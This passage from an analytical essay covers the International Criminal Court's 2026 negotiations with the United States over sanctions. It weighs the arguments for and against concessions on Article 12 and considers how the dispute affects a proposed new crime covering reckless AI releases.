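The Assembly's members replied on 7 December 2026 by unanimously agreeing on terms for talks. They will set up a contact group of up to eleven states, including the Netherlands. The group's first priority is to get the sanctions lifted, and it must report every month and cannot make decisions for the other members. 凤凰网's *国际刑事法院将与美谈判，力争解除制裁* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Kyodo, adds that each region was to choose one or two states by 21 December and that Japan was likely to take part. In a second resolution, the members expressed deep concern about attempted retaliation against Court staff and condemned efforts to make members withdraw, without naming the United States.

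The members could not have met the main American demand by April. An amendment to Article 12 falls under the general rule, so 110 of the 125 members would have to ratify it, and it would take effect a year later. The members could adopt a text, promise to ratify it and hope that this satisfied Washington. According to *Regret Is Not a Defence* (Jimenez Martinez, 2026), the State Department has asked only for progress during the six months, which leaves room for such a deal.

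### Whether members should make concessions

The American government is the main advocate of concessions and has threatened to dismantle the Court "piece by piece" if allies do not join its campaign (Lee, 2026, *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions*). Berendsen condemned the sanctions but thought the six-month delay "creates scope for dialogue". There is a respectable practical case for going further. A court that cannot pay its staff or protect witnesses cannot help victims in Sudan or Congo, and the Court is unlikely to arrest an American or Russian leader anyway. Members might therefore give up a power they can rarely use in order to keep the Court's other powers.

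Kersten replies that accepting the American terms would do as much damage as the sanctions, because the worst offenders would benefit and the Court would seem to serve the powerful. Kyra Wigard, a law professor at Utrecht, told Reuters that members must refuse any deal that requires dropping an investigation or rewriting the treaty. Concessions also might not work. The Court's judges recently ended the investigation into alleged American crimes in Afghanistan, but the sanctions remained. According to Kersten, Trump has openly said that the campaign is about protecting Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. A promise to leave Americans alone might therefore not be enough.

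Opponents of concessions seem to have the stronger case on Article 12. The territorial rule allows the Court to protect people in member states from outsiders, and concessions would take away much of that protection from states that joined for it. A narrower bargain, such as a promise to give American courts more time to investigate first, would weaken that protection far less and fit the existing rule of complementarity.

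The dispute makes any extension to AI less likely in the next few years. Diplomats who might have negotiated a new crime are trying to keep the Court's bank accounts open, and governments that fear American retaliation have little reason to sponsor a proposal that would alarm American technology companies. The unanimous vote in December is weak evidence of resolve, since it committed members to little more than discussion.

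Supporters of a new crime might try to reduce opposition by exempting nationals of non-party states, as members did for the crime of aggression in 2010. A text with that exemption would be easier to adopt and could still serve as a model for national laws. But a British manager could then face trial for a reckless release in London, while an American manager who caused the same deaths there could not. Companies would have a reason to move their riskiest work, and the managers responsible for it, to the United States. The exemption might also weaken the members' position in the present dispute, because American negotiators could argue that it should apply to the existing crimes too.
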